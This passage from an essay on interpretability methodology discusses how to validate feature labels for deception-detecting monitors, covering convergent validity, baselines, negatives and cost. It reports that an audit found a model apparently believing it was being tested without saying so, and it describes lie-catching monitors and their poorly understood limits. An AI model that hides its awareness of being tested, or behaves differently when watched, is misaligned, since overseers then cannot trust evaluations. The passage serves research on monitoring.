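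Without a key, researchers can still look for convergent validity, which is agreement between independent methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to translate activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the text to be true. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The team checked such findings with other interpretability techniques and varied prompts. This approach works as long as the methods don't share an error.

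### Is usefulness enough?

Another objection is that a tool that solves a real problem needs no further test. Some leading teams now work largely on this basis. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say their team at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it can try to solve directly, with empirical feedback on its progress. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

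Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. The interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks fully, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is about how well the monitors work and doesn't depend on whether anyone has found the model's true features.

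This attitude is mostly right for a monitor. A developer who wants to catch lies doesn't need to know whether a latent represents deception, and Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can still be useful for control even if the explanation of how it works is wrong.

A tool is useful for a particular task on particular data, but people rely on its name when the data change. If the developers in the hypothetical case had tested their latent only on invented facts, it would have caught 96 percent of them. Anyone who then used it to catch false denials would be relying on the word "deception", because the test included no denials. For now, they would have little experience to rely on instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

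Success at a task also doesn't show that the named concepts were responsible. In *SAE-Audit*, a probe on SAE latents was 7.9 points more accurate than a probe on neurons at predicting whether trials would be completed, but only "at least as accurate" as a probe on the random dictionary. The tests of the names did clearly separate the SAE from the random dictionary.

A claim about usefulness also needs its own baseline, the simplest method that does the same job. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in. A plain direction, the difference between two average activations, scored 84.5, and the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap, but a developer who only wanted to control the language would pick the plain direction.

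A team that judges a monitor by how useful it is can reasonably skip retraining the SAE and testing for a causal role. But it still has to test the monitor on the subtypes, on negatives about the same topic and at a realistic frequency of the concept, because the monitor's usefulness depends on how it performs there.

### What the procedure costs

The invented test used 10,000 labelled outputs, but 300 would have been enough to show its main results. With 50 lies of each of four types and 100 honest texts about lying, the researchers could expect the latent to be active on about 48, 40, 4 and 2 of the lies, by type, and on about 30 of the honest texts. Even allowing for sampling error, they could be fairly sure that it is active on less than 20 percent of either kind of denial. Measuring a false alarm rate well below 1 percent requires many more examples, but it matters mainly to someone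 who plans to run the monitor.

Better negatives can also take little extra work. Klein tried choosing probes by how well they ranked only the conflicting cases, such as good service with bad food. This requires extra labels but no rewritten texts. For Qwen2.5-7B probes that predict whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, this method reduced the effect of changing the person's gender from 22 to 13 percent of the gap between the two professions, and AUROC fell by only 0.001. Rewriting texts takes more work. When a language model added or removed negations in product reviews, two judges together accepted only 58 percent of the edits.

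Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU, so training five with different seeds would take two and a half days. The largest models would require far more computing time, and a team that doesn't have it can at least report that its claim rests on a single run.

Not every label needs this much testing. Anthropic asks readers to treat its *Circuits Updates* like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and a latent's name presented that way can be a guess. The name needs much better support if a developer wants to cite the latent's inactivity as evidence that a model is honest.
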